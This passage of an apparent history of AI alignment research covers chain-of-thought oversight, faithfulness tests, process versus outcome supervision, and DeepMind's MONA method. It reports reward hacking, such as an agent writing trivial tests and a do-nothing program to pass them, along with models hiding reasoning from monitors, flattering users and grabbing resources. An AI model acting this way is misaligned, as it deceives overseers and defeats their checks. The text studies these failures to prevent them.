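In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, a machine-learning engineer who had moved into safety research, proposed a simpler route, which was to use models' chain of thought for oversight. Researchers had recently found that chain of thought improves models' results in logic and mathematics. The proposal would therefore build a safety technique on a capability technique, the reverse of what happened with RLHF.

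The proposal, *externalized reasoning oversight*, depends on three conditions:

- Researchers can test whether the written reasoning is authentic, meaning roughly that no reasoning they would disapprove of could go unnoticed.
- They can build models that pass those tests.
- They can oversee the reasoning and act on what they find.

For the first condition, Lanham planned to change the reasoning text and see how that affected the answer. If a model gives the same answer whatever the text contains, the text probably didn't produce the answer. For the second, developers might use a model with fewer layers, which can do less internal reasoning before it has to write something down. That could make the model worse, but Lanham hoped the written steps would compensate. The models also had to be competitive enough to be a realistic alternative to ordinary ones.

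The third condition allows two responses. An automatic monitor could look for deception or attempts to gain power and block the resulting action. Or developers could train the model to reason in ways that people approve of. Lanham warned that such training might teach the model to hide its reasoning, perhaps by encoding messages in innocent-looking text.

Ought welcomed Lanham's idea in a comment and said the main difference was that Ought wanted to avoid training the whole reasoning process end to end, while Lanham left that open. Ought also wanted separate steps that couldn't see the larger task, so that the final answer would have to depend on what the steps had written.

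Other commenters raised two problems. Many decisions are easier to make than to explain, so a model that has to justify everything may lose to one that doesn't. And if developers reward a model for correct conclusions, it may start using words in ways that help it reach the answer but that a person would misunderstand. On the first problem, someone else argued that mathematics and programming are unusually easy to write down step by step, and that success in fields like those might be enough for AI to transform the economy.

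Another objection was that an AI might harm people through some large project without ever writing a harmful thought for a monitor to find. The critic who raised it guessed that when people drive a species to extinction, they nearly always do so as a side effect of changing its environment, without intending to kill it. Lanham replied that the proposal was meant to catch bad reasoning, and that other failures would need other methods. An overseer who reads the reasoning can spot a bad intention, but still has to work out the consequences of a complicated plan.

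### How much accuracy faithful reasoning cost

A year later Lanham and other Anthropic researchers tried to measure the first condition. Reasoning is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reported that models sometimes ignore the reasoning they write, depending on the task and the size of the model.

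Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested factored cognition by giving a model from Anthropic's Claude family 1,200 multiple-choice questions and comparing three ways of reasoning. The first was ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model wrote and answered smaller questions in one continuous text. In the third, it answered each smaller question separately, usually without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers.

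The researchers tested faithfulness in several ways. In one test, they inserted a mistake into a reasoning step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers measured how much accuracy fell. The model never mentioned the suggestion in the reasoning they examined, so a large fall meant something outside the stated reasoning had influenced its answers.

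| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Smaller questions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Smaller questions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering the smaller questions separately gave the most faithful reasoning but was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. It was still more accurate than having the model answer immediately after seeing worked examples, which scored 79.7 percent. The alignment tax is therefore positive compared with a model that reasons in writing and negative compared with one that doesn't. The comparison with chain of thought matters more to a developer, since chain of thought was easy to use and already well known.

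Putting the smaller questions in one text barely reduced accuracy and made the answer depend much more on the reasoning, but it was the worst method when the user suggested a wrong answer. The tests covered one model, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought further training might produce a method that was best on both accuracy and faithfulness. At the time, making reasoning more readable or more faithful could still conflict with improving capability.

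### Christiano's case for language-model agents

Christiano made a broader argument for readable steps in July 2023. He was then running the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team tested whether AI models could do dangerous things. The team had to decide how much to publish about the abilities of language-model agents, since its findings might also help people build better agents. Christiano, speaking for himself, favoured publishing more.

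Christiano used "agents" to mean systems like AutoGPT, which has a language model repeatedly choose and carry out the next step towards a goal. He considered them an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. A person would probably rate each step highly given the goal, so the system has no score for final results to game. The model can also be weaker at any given level of overall ability if the program around it does more of the work, and Christiano expected weaker models to be less likely to deceive their developers by behaving well only during training. And people can inspect or change a system more easily when its parts exchange readable text.

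His second argument was a version of the overhang argument he had used for RLHF. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered for performance, a small investment later would produce a sudden jump.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, because fewer easy improvements would be left. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because safety researchers could study more realistic systems and governments would pay more attention. Let r be the share of the day that comes back and v the value of a later day compared with one now. The net gain, measured in present days, is

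v × r − 1.

With Christiano's figures this is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. Powerful AI arrives half a day sooner, but the remaining time is worth more. He was sympathetic to estimates of the returned share from 0 to 0.9, and across that range the result goes from a net loss to a net gain.

| Share of the day returned | Later day worth the same | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth four times as much |
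|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The middle column uses his main estimate, and the last column reflects his view that a later day might often be worth much more than double. None of these numbers was measured. Christiano pointed out that the returned share has to average zero across all kinds of AI progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. A positive share for agents therefore depends on agents being neglected compared with areas such as computer hardware, where he thought the share was well below zero.

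The calculation also leaves out some of the investment that better agents would attract to AI as a whole. Suppose that improving agents saves one day directly, half of which is regained later, and that new investment saves another half day, none of which is regained. The total loss is then 1.5 present days and the time regained is still worth 1, so the net loss is half a day. Christiano acknowledged this effect and said he was ambivalent, but he tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance once he counted their safety advantages.

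Even so, he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a safety strategy. Capability researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher would add little. The argument was a reason to worry less about acceleration as a side effect of useful work, such as publishing test results. He guessed that the benefit of sharing information about what AI could do was five to ten times the harm from the resulting acceleration.

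### Habryka's reply about end-to-end training

Oliver Habryka, who had argued with Christiano about RLHF earlier that year, thought this described the wrong kind of agent. He saw little evidence that splitting tasks into readable parts improved performance, and said AutoGPT didn't really work. He expected companies to improve agents by training them end to end with reinforcement learning in complicated environments. Such agents would do more of their planning internally, and Habryka thought this was one of the worst ways for AI to develop if people wanted to align it. He suggested that Christiano say he favoured one specific technique rather than language-model agents in general.

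Christiano revised the post to clarify that he meant improvements to the program around the model, but he disagreed about where the field was going. He expected the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after reasoning or using tools to keep growing. He gave a 50 percent chance that splitting tasks into parts that can't see each other's context would help about as much as chain of thought had. He thought end-to-end training would add only a little, probably less than RLHF. He also expected models trained that way to keep using steps people could at least superficially understand.

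The evidence available then was mixed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had found that separate contexts lowered accuracy compared with chain of thought, which favours Habryka on the narrow question. Reppert and colleagues had found large gains from splitting tasks, but mainly where the model struggled with long documents. Another commenter cited Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had shown that several parts of the program around the model mattered. Habryka accepted the example, but thought a company like OpenAI would get most of the same benefit from reinforcement learning.

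If Habryka was right about the direction of the field, Christiano's safety argument no longer applied to the agents that companies would build. The overhang argument would remain, but on its own it showed only that the benefits would offset the harms. Developers did turn to rewarding models for correct answers from 2024. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, whose writer had earlier called language models a potentially safe path, argued that rewarding final results makes the chain of thought untrustworthy.

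## The mathematics experiments and the negative alignment tax, 2022 to 2023

When Ought argued for process oversight in April 2022, nobody had trained language models with process supervision and with outcome supervision on the same written task and compared the errors. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made that comparison later that year in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), and found that both kinds of supervision gave about the same number of right answers. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two using a stronger model and about eighty times as many step labels. They found that process supervision gave more right answers, but didn't measure how often the reasoning behind those answers was wrong.

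### School arithmetic at DeepMind

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. One problem is to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The answers are all whole numbers, so a program can check them. The collection also includes solutions written by people. The team trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 7,118 of the problems and tested it on another 1,319.

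The model started in one of two ways. Either it saw five worked examples in its prompt, or it learned to imitate the human solutions to all the training problems. Imitation counts as process supervision here because the model learns from every step. Some versions then went through a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on the best of them. The team tried three ways of choosing the best:

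- keep solutions that end in the right answer;
- keep the solution that an outcome reward model (ORM) scores highest;
- build a solution one step at a time, with a process reward model (PRM) choosing each step from 96 candidates.

In the test, the model again wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The team took either the most common answer (a plain vote) or the answer whose solutions had the highest total score from a reward model (a weighted vote). If three solutions end in 12 and score 0.2 each, and one ends in 14 and scores 0.9, the plain vote gives 12 and the weighted vote gives 14.

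The ORM learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would reach the right answer, so its training needed only the answer key. Training the PRM also required people to read the model's solutions next to a correct one and mark the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to get the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the test for this job, and the team later threw out the work of four of them. That left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. Because this was so little data, the team built the PRM by training the finished ORM further, so the PRM had learned from final answers too.

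### Similar answers, different reasoning

The table shows the versions for which the team measured trace error, the share of correct-answer solutions that contain a wrong step.

| Starting point | Reinforcement learning based on | Answer picked by | Wrong answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | None | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
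| Human solutions | Final answers | Vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Five examples | Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions | Final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Five examples | ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
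| Human solutions | PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Training on final answers was almost as good as imitating human solutions at producing correct answers. The error rates were 23.5 percent for final-answer training and 22.3 percent for imitation. When an ORM helped select the answers, they fell to 16.6 and 14.8 percent. Final-answer training also needed far less human input, because an answer is a few characters long while a written solution is hundreds of words or symbols long.

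The models' reasoning differed more. Uesato and colleagues report a trace error of 12.4 percent for the model that started from five examples and trained on final answers, compared with 3.8 percent for what they call their best process-based method, which trained on PRM scores. In the face-mask problem, an answer-trained model correctly worked out that the man uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still got the right total of 12. A pupil couldn't learn much from that reasoning, but it isn't deceptive.

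These trace error rates are rough estimates. Two people rated solutions to 200 problems for each model and often disagreed about whether a solution with the right answer contained a mistake. Their agreement was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lower end of each range counts only the solutions that both raters faulted, and the upper end counts those that either did. The ranges for 12.4 and 3.8 percent overlap, although the answer-trained model does worse at both ends. Uesato and colleagues also printed five randomly chosen trace errors from an answer-trained model. They thought one was a correct solution that a rater had marked down for a blank line. In another, the marked step contained a tiny rounding error inside a calculator expression.

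The model's starting point also mattered a great deal. The paper's summary says that every model trained directly on final answers had a high trace error, the lowest being 12.4 percent. But the table includes a model that first imitated human solutions, then trained on final answers, and had a trace error of 3.7 percent once an ORM picked its answers, between the two PRM results of 3.5 and 3.8 percent. This result can't be credited to outcome supervision alone, because the model had already trained on human examples of sound reasoning.

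A harder case for process supervision is the model that saw only five worked examples and then trained on ORM scores. Its trace error was 5.5 percent, and nobody had labelled a single step for it. The ORM seems to have learned to check reasoning by itself. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time and the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer, so the ORM learned the easier skill. They warned that this might not hold in other subjects. (*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that deliberately trains a step checker from outcome labels.)

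The team measured one practical benefit of sound reasoning. When a model may decline to answer, a reward model can pick out the questions it is least sure of. When models declined 30 percent of questions, their error rate fell about fivefold if they had imitated human solutions, from 14.1 to 2.7 percent in the best case, and about threefold for the model trained only on answers. But on harder problems from another collection, every version got 60 to 70 percent wrong, and the kind of supervision made no noticeable difference.

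### 800,000 judgments of GPT-4's working

Lightman and colleagues used that harder collection, MATH, which contains competition problems for high-school students. A version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote all the solutions, one step per line. They trained reward models to judge these solutions, but did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. They tested each reward model with *best-of-N selection*, in which it chose one of N solutions to a problem, and checked whether the chosen solution ended in the right answer.

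Judging the steps took expertise. Lightman (2023) said in a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, that the labellers included doctoral students in mathematics and physics, who earned a little more than they would have as teaching assistants. They knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. The project produced PRM800K, a public collection of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get enough problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training data and kept 500 for testing.

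To avoid wasting much of this effort on obviously bad solutions, the team mostly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the latest PRM rated highly. The PRM must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these. The team retrained the PRM about ten times as labels came in. In the collection, 14 percent of the solutions reach the right answer, although 73 percent of the labelled steps are correct.

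The PRM's score for a solution is the product of its estimates for the steps. Suppose it gives the four steps of one solution 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, and gives all four steps of another solution 0.90. The scores are

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90 ≈ 0.34

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.66.

The second solution ranks higher even though the first has two steps that look safer, because one doubtful step is enough to ruin a solution. Multiplying also lowers the scores of longer solutions. A ten-step solution with 0.95 for every step scores about 0.60 and ranks below the four-step solution at 0.66, although each of its steps is more likely to be right. The team also tried using the lowest step score instead of the product, and counting neutral steps as wrong, but these choices changed the final result by less than one percentage point.

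The team trained the ORM on 100 randomly chosen solutions to each problem, more than ten times as many solutions as the PRM had, and used a program to check the answers.

### How much better the PRM chose

For each of the 500 MATH problems, the reward models chose from 1,860 solutions. Lightman and colleagues also tested them on recent American school examinations and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions per question. These tests came out after OpenAI had collected GPT-4's original training data, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them.

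| Test | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 competitions (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All newer tests together | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM solved 29 more of the 500 MATH problems than the ORM, a lead of 5.8 percentage points. Its lead on the newer tests was larger, at about nine points. The ORM did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams, so outcome supervision was a weak baseline there, and it beat the vote overall only because of the competition questions. Each test is small, but the PRM did best on every one, which makes it unlikely that it had just learned the peculiarities of MATH.

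The gap on MATH also widened as the number of solutions grew. A longer list contains more correct solutions, but also more wrong ones that the reward model rates highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's choices became slightly worse as the list got longer, while the PRM's did not.

### Why step labels helped

The main comparison was unfair in several ways. The PRM was trained on carefully selected mistakes, and the ORM on a much larger random sample. The ORM's training data also included solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, which the automatic check marked as correct. Collecting new human labels for every variation was too expensive, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the experiment with much smaller models and used the large PRM instead of people to label solutions.

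The researchers trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and changed only the labels. The first set of labels recorded whether the final answer was right. The second recorded whether the large PRM accepted every step, which ruled out most solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, but each solution still got a single label. The third recorded the large PRM's judgment of each step up to the first mistake.

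Step labels gave the best results whether the team used one solution per problem or 200. Labeling whole solutions with the large PRM came second, and checking final answers came last. So part of the advantage of process supervision came from not rewarding solutions that reached the right answer by luck, and part from showing where a mistake was. The location of a mistake is most useful on hard problems, because nearly every solution contains one and labeling another solution wrong adds little information.

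In his talk, Lightman suggested that a lot more data might close the part of the gap that came from locating mistakes. An ORM trained on enough failed solutions could learn which steps cause the failures. If so, step labels mainly let a reward model learn from fewer solutions, and outcome labels could eventually achieve the same results. How much that matters depends on whether human labels or computing power is scarcer. In the small-scale experiments, selecting convincing mistakes to label further reduced the number of labelled solutions needed for the same result, by a factor of about 2.6.

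Lightman and colleagues thought the amount of data also explained why the DeepMind team had found so little difference in final answers. In their small-scale experiments, a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision gave similar results, and process supervision did better only with more data. This explanation is plausible, but the DeepMind study also used easier problems and a weaker model, and nobody repeated it with more labels to see which difference mattered.

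### What the negative tax was a tax on

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), added the qualification "at least in the math domain". Lightman was more cautious in a July talk, saying the project might be an example of a negative tax. The version presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2024 kept the original wording, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* later extended the idea to alignment techniques in general.

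The claim rests on the PRM's 78.2 percent against the ORM's 72.4 percent. Both figures measure how well a reward model picks from many attempts by the same generator. The generator itself was no more likely than before to solve a problem on its first attempt. OpenAI's announcement blurred this when it said that the company had trained a model to a new record "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which a reader could easily take to mean that GPT-4 had learned to reason better. Lightman described using the labels to train better generators as an open question.

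The existing evidence on that question was not encouraging. When the DeepMind team used reward models for reinforcement learning, 12.9 percent of answers were wrong with PRM scores and 12.7 percent with ORM scores. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a generator with rewards from models trained on PRM800K. PRM rewards raised accuracy on GSM8K by as much as a third but lowered it on MATH, while ORM rewards raised accuracy on MATH but did not help on GSM8K. The results also depended heavily on how the team combined the step scores. The version that did best on GSM8K used only the highest step score, so one good step could earn a bad solution a high reward.

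Pan and colleagues used a generator with 1.3 billion parameters and even smaller reward models, so their experiment is weak evidence about what would have happened with GPT-4. It does show that a PRM that is good at choosing solutions is not necessarily good for training a generator. During reinforcement learning, the generator adapts to the reward model and can learn to exploit its weaknesses, whereas a fixed generator can exploit them only by chance. Later models made this gap in the evidence more important. According to the survey *Thinking Machines* (2025), the success of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on outcome rewards alone, challenged the claim that process supervision works better. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes PRM scores as often noisy.

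The claim also leaves out the cost of the roughly one million step labels, which Lightman called very expensive. OpenAI did not publish the figure, but the team had 1,085,590 labels before filtering. If each took 30 seconds, which is only a guess, the labeling would have taken about 9,000 hours of work by people with advanced training. In Leike's division of the alignment tax, process supervision had a negative performance tax and a positive development tax, and the paper reported only the performance tax.

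Whether the total was negative depends on what else OpenAI could have done with the money. It could have bought computing power to produce more solutions for the ORM, or paid experts to write new training problems. The experiments don't compare process supervision with either of these. They do show that a company that already has this data would prefer to use it. Because OpenAI released PRM800K, other developers could get some of the benefit without paying for the labels, though they would have to pay for their own step labels in other subjects.

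The project is also a doubtful example of safety research with a capability benefit. It came from MathGen, an OpenAI team that Lightman said was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at the company, co-wrote the paper, but the team's purpose was close to the definition of capability research. Alex Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, later told Scientific American that he was on MathGen too, though that doesn't mean the Olympiad model used process supervision. The 2023 result is weak support for the idea that safety researchers who ignore capability will find techniques that companies want, because a capability team found the better method and then pointed out that it might also be safer.

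### Which safety benefits anyone had measured

Lightman and colleagues gave several reasons to think process supervision is safer. It rewards reasoning that people approve of, so a model's reasoning should be easier to follow. It also avoids using results as a proxy for good behaviour, since a model might learn to exploit that proxy. These arguments are about how models would behave after training on such rewards, but the OpenAI team did not train a generator that way.

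The team also did not measure trace error. They checked the final answers of the solutions the PRM chose but did not have people grade the reasoning. They cited the DeepMind study as evidence that process supervision reduces wrong reasoning behind right answers. But that study had found a large difference between training on final answers and process supervision, and almost none between the two kinds of reward model. Among models that only imitated human solutions, picking with a PRM gave 14.1 percent wrong answers and a trace error of 3.5 percent, while picking with an ORM gave 14.8 and 4.4 percent. The difference in trace error is much smaller than the disagreement between raters.

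The claim of a negative tax therefore combines a capability gain from one experiment with a safety gain from another. GPT-4's PRM may well have chosen solutions with sounder reasoning than the ORM did, since the PRM had learned to detect wrong steps and the ORM had learned partly from solutions that reached the right answer by luck. Having people grade a few hundred of the chosen solutions would have tested this.

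The OpenAI study's most safety-relevant result is that, on easy problems, searching through more solutions made the ORM's choices slightly worse but not the PRM's. Choosing the highest-scoring solution from a long list puts optimization pressure on a reward model, much as reinforcement learning does, so the result suggests that a PRM may be harder to game. The pressure was mild, though, because the generator wasn't trained to score well with either model.

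The PRM did make mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the chance that the bags end up as they began. The generator counted five ways, one for each colour, and the PRM accepted the step. There are ten, because after Alice's move Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour she gave him, and he can return either. A model trained on a grader's scores might learn to produce wrong steps like this one that look reasonable to the grader.

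Neither study tested the dangers that most concern safety researchers. Uesato and colleagues argued, much as Ought had, that a model gains nothing from tampering with later feedback if people judge each action on its own. But they could not test this with primary-school word problems, which give a model no opportunity to manipulate anyone, and they listed it among the benefits that experiments had yet to confirm.

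### Why mathematics is a special case

Lightman and colleagues wrote that they did not know how far their results would apply beyond mathematics. Uesato and colleagues gave a reason to expect differences in other domains, where bad behaviour can improve the measured result. In mathematics, bad steps usually lead to bad answers, so training a model on answers also pushes it to reason well.

Suppose an adviser that gives honest answers satisfies 80 percent of its users, and one that flatters them satisfies 90 percent. Process supervision with a grader who rejects flattering steps will produce the honest adviser, which scores ten points lower on the company's own measure. The alignment tax would then be positive in exactly the case where the method prevents harm. In mathematics the method has little such harm to prevent, so a negative tax is easier to achieve and less informative about safety.

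Process supervision also requires people who understand the work. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of chip design, where a developer can train a system to reduce a chip's area and power consumption by measuring both, but grading each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. Lightman expected the same difficulty with harder mathematics, because fewer people can judge a solution to an Olympiad problem and their time costs more.

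On the other hand, step grading can work where no answer key exists. A mathematician in Lightman's audience asked about proofs, which have no final number to check, and Lightman replied that his method needs only someone who can judge each step. Ought had expected process-based systems to be most useful for this kind of task. But both teams measured their results on problems with known answers, so neither could show that step grading works as well when the grader has no answer to consult.

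## Training on approval instead of results, 2023 to 2025

Unlike the steps in an algebra solution, an agent's actions, such as sending emails or running software, change things in the outside world, and some of those changes can make a high score easier to earn later. Approval-based training removes the reward for such changes by scoring each action before anyone sees its results. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (Byrnes, 2023) describes a version favoured by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who got the idea mainly from Paul Christiano. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind tested much the same method under the name MONA. It stopped the cheating it was designed to stop, but the tests were too simple to show how much performance a commercial agent would lose.

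### Karnofsky's scheme

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, first misunderstood the proposal and worked it out in a long exchange with Karnofsky. In his reconstruction, training goes as follows:

1. The model thinks in isolation. It can use a scratchpad and a saved copy of the internet, but it can't contact anyone or send data out.
2. It proposes one step in the outside world, such as an email to a supplier. Normally a person or a simple script then carries out the step.
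3. For a small share of proposals, the developer pauses the system and an auditor judges how good the step looks, perhaps next to other steps the model could have proposed. Nobody carries out the step during the audit.
4. Training uses that judgment to adjust only the thinking the model has done since its previous step.

Suppose the model has to design a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. Early on, it asks a supplier for a login to the ordering system. Weeks later it uses the login to copy a rival's confidential plans, and the design succeeds. If training rewards the finished design, it reinforces every step that led to it, including the request for the login. Under Karnofsky's scheme, the request gets only the score an auditor would give it in advance, and the later success doesn't raise that score. The auditor doesn't have to predict how the login might be used. If the request just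 looks less useful than asking for a price list, training favours asking for the price list.

The scheme doesn't require readable reasoning. The model may think for five hours in a form nobody can follow and then propose an email, because it can't affect the world while it thinks. Ought, by contrast, wanted people to understand the steps of the reasoning.

### What Byrnes thought it would solve

Byrnes agreed that the scheme blocks one route to dangerous AI, in which a model sometimes takes a small, problematic action to gain money, influence or computing power. The action helps with the task and nobody notices it, so training reinforces it, and over time such actions become bolder and more effective. If training never rewards an action for its actual consequences, this reinforcement does not occur.

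Training would still reward proposals that look better than they are. Byrnes expected the model's explanations to grow more elaborate over time and become manipulative, or false where auditors couldn't check them. But he accepted Karnofsky's argument that a habit of overselling the next step is much less dangerous than a habit of seizing resources.

Byrnes was more worried about *goal misgeneralization*, where a model learns a goal that fits its training but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. An auditor judges a step partly by what she expects to happen next, so a model that predicts the future well will also be good at predicting her judgment. He thought such a model would probably come to prefer some futures to others. Training would strengthen those preferences as long as they helped the model in audits, and a capable model might later act on them in situations no audit had covered.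 It would also have the skills to do so, because training would reward it for planning, inventing strategies and anticipating the auditor during its periods of isolated thinking.

Karnofsky replied that this seemed noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding a model for unintended outcomes. Both were predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody had built, and the scheme's safety value depends heavily on who is right. If Byrnes is right, developers still need a way to shape or inspect a model's motives, and Byrnes didn't think approval-based training would make that easier.

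### A tax that might be infinite

Byrnes was more concerned about the alignment tax. He thought it might be zero or negative for the models of 2023, which weren't very good at working things out for themselves. But he expected it to be enormous for transformative AI, perhaps so large that "this kind of AGI just plain can't do anything of significance".

He argues that a model trained this way is not rewarded for the project's success, so it proposes whatever would look best in an audit. It will therefore propose a useful step only if the auditor can tell that step apart from a huge number of similar steps that would achieve nothing. Telling them apart is much harder than confirming that one step is reasonable.

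An AI designing an airplane might propose asking the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. That could be an important question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't know whether it matters more than thousands of others. To find out, she might have to redo much of the project.

Steps that gather information are also hard to judge. Byrnes imagined a model that reports being unsure about a laser safety rule and requests the official standard, which costs $225. The auditor can't see whether the model is really unsure, so training will favour purchases that sound helpful to the auditor, which may not be the ones that would clear up the model's confusion.

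The usual example of a good action whose value an auditor would miss is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake.

Another commentator had made the general objection more simply, saying that a great deal of productivity is lost if the supervisor has to understand everything that is going on, unless she is as capable as the system she supervises. The commentator added that human organisations already accept this loss. They may lose most of the potential productivity of many of their most capable people by making them answer to others, but they often decide that the alternative is worse.

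Byrnes thought the comparison made the method look too normal. Even a lazy or dishonest employee cares a little about what happens after an email goes out, if only because they will meet the boss again next week. The model would be more like someone who always believes that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then judge the unsent email. A company can get by with supervisors who understand only part of the work because its employees also care somewhat about what the work is for.

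This estimate of the tax depends on how people build advanced AI, as Byrnes warned. He assumed *actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns how its world works, with one part choosing actions and another estimating how well they will turn out. He put this in the same broad category as how a human brain learns during its lifetime, and said his conclusions might not apply to language models. The assumption matters a lot because a system that learns what to do almost entirely from audits can learn only what the auditors are able to reward. A language model has already learned from human writing how people go about projects, so it may ask the bolt supplier the right question even if the auditors wouldn't have favoured it.

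### How MONA changes the reward

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to look only one step ahead and left the long-term thinking to an overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Byrnes later added "MONA" to the title of his essay.

David Lindner, who worked on the project, said in an interview (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*) that the team had set out to study process supervision. Some people had used that term for exactly this method, but by 2025 it usually meant rewarding each step and training the model to maximise the sum of the rewards.

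Whether training adds up the rewards is the formal difference between the two. At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r(i) + a(i),

where a(i) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may try to predict the consequences, but the estimate can't depend on what actually happened.

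Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns a reward equal to the share of tests it passes. An overseer scores thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.7. The program would pass 60 percent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. With γ set to 1, ordinary training adds the later reward to the overseer's score for the tests, so it favours trivial tests (0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7) over thorough ones (0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4). MONA trains the test-writing step on the overseer's score alone, so it favours thorough tests. Both methods use the same step scores, so scoring each step isn't enough to prevent this kind of cheating.

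If the overseer gave both sets of tests 0.8, MONA wouldn't favor either set, and the result would depend on which the agent already tended to write. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, pressed Lindner on this case, Lindner replied that preparations for reward hacking usually look odd to people, even when they can't say what is wrong, so an honest step should score at least slightly higher.

Farquhar and colleagues also used a causal diagram of each kind of training to prove that an ordinary agent can gain by influencing all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent can gain only by influencing the immediate state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can still gain by fooling the overseer about the current step, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. The proof covers only what training rewards, so a model could still have picked up a bad goal in some other way, which was Byrnes's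 remaining worry.

### Three tests of MONA

The DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where cheating takes at least two steps, and used the same rewards for both methods in each comparison.

In the coding experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but wasn't told to check whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

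The loan test asked the same model to summarise a loan application and then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The team had invented the data so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English one rejected, while an applicant's finances pointed to the right decision only 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

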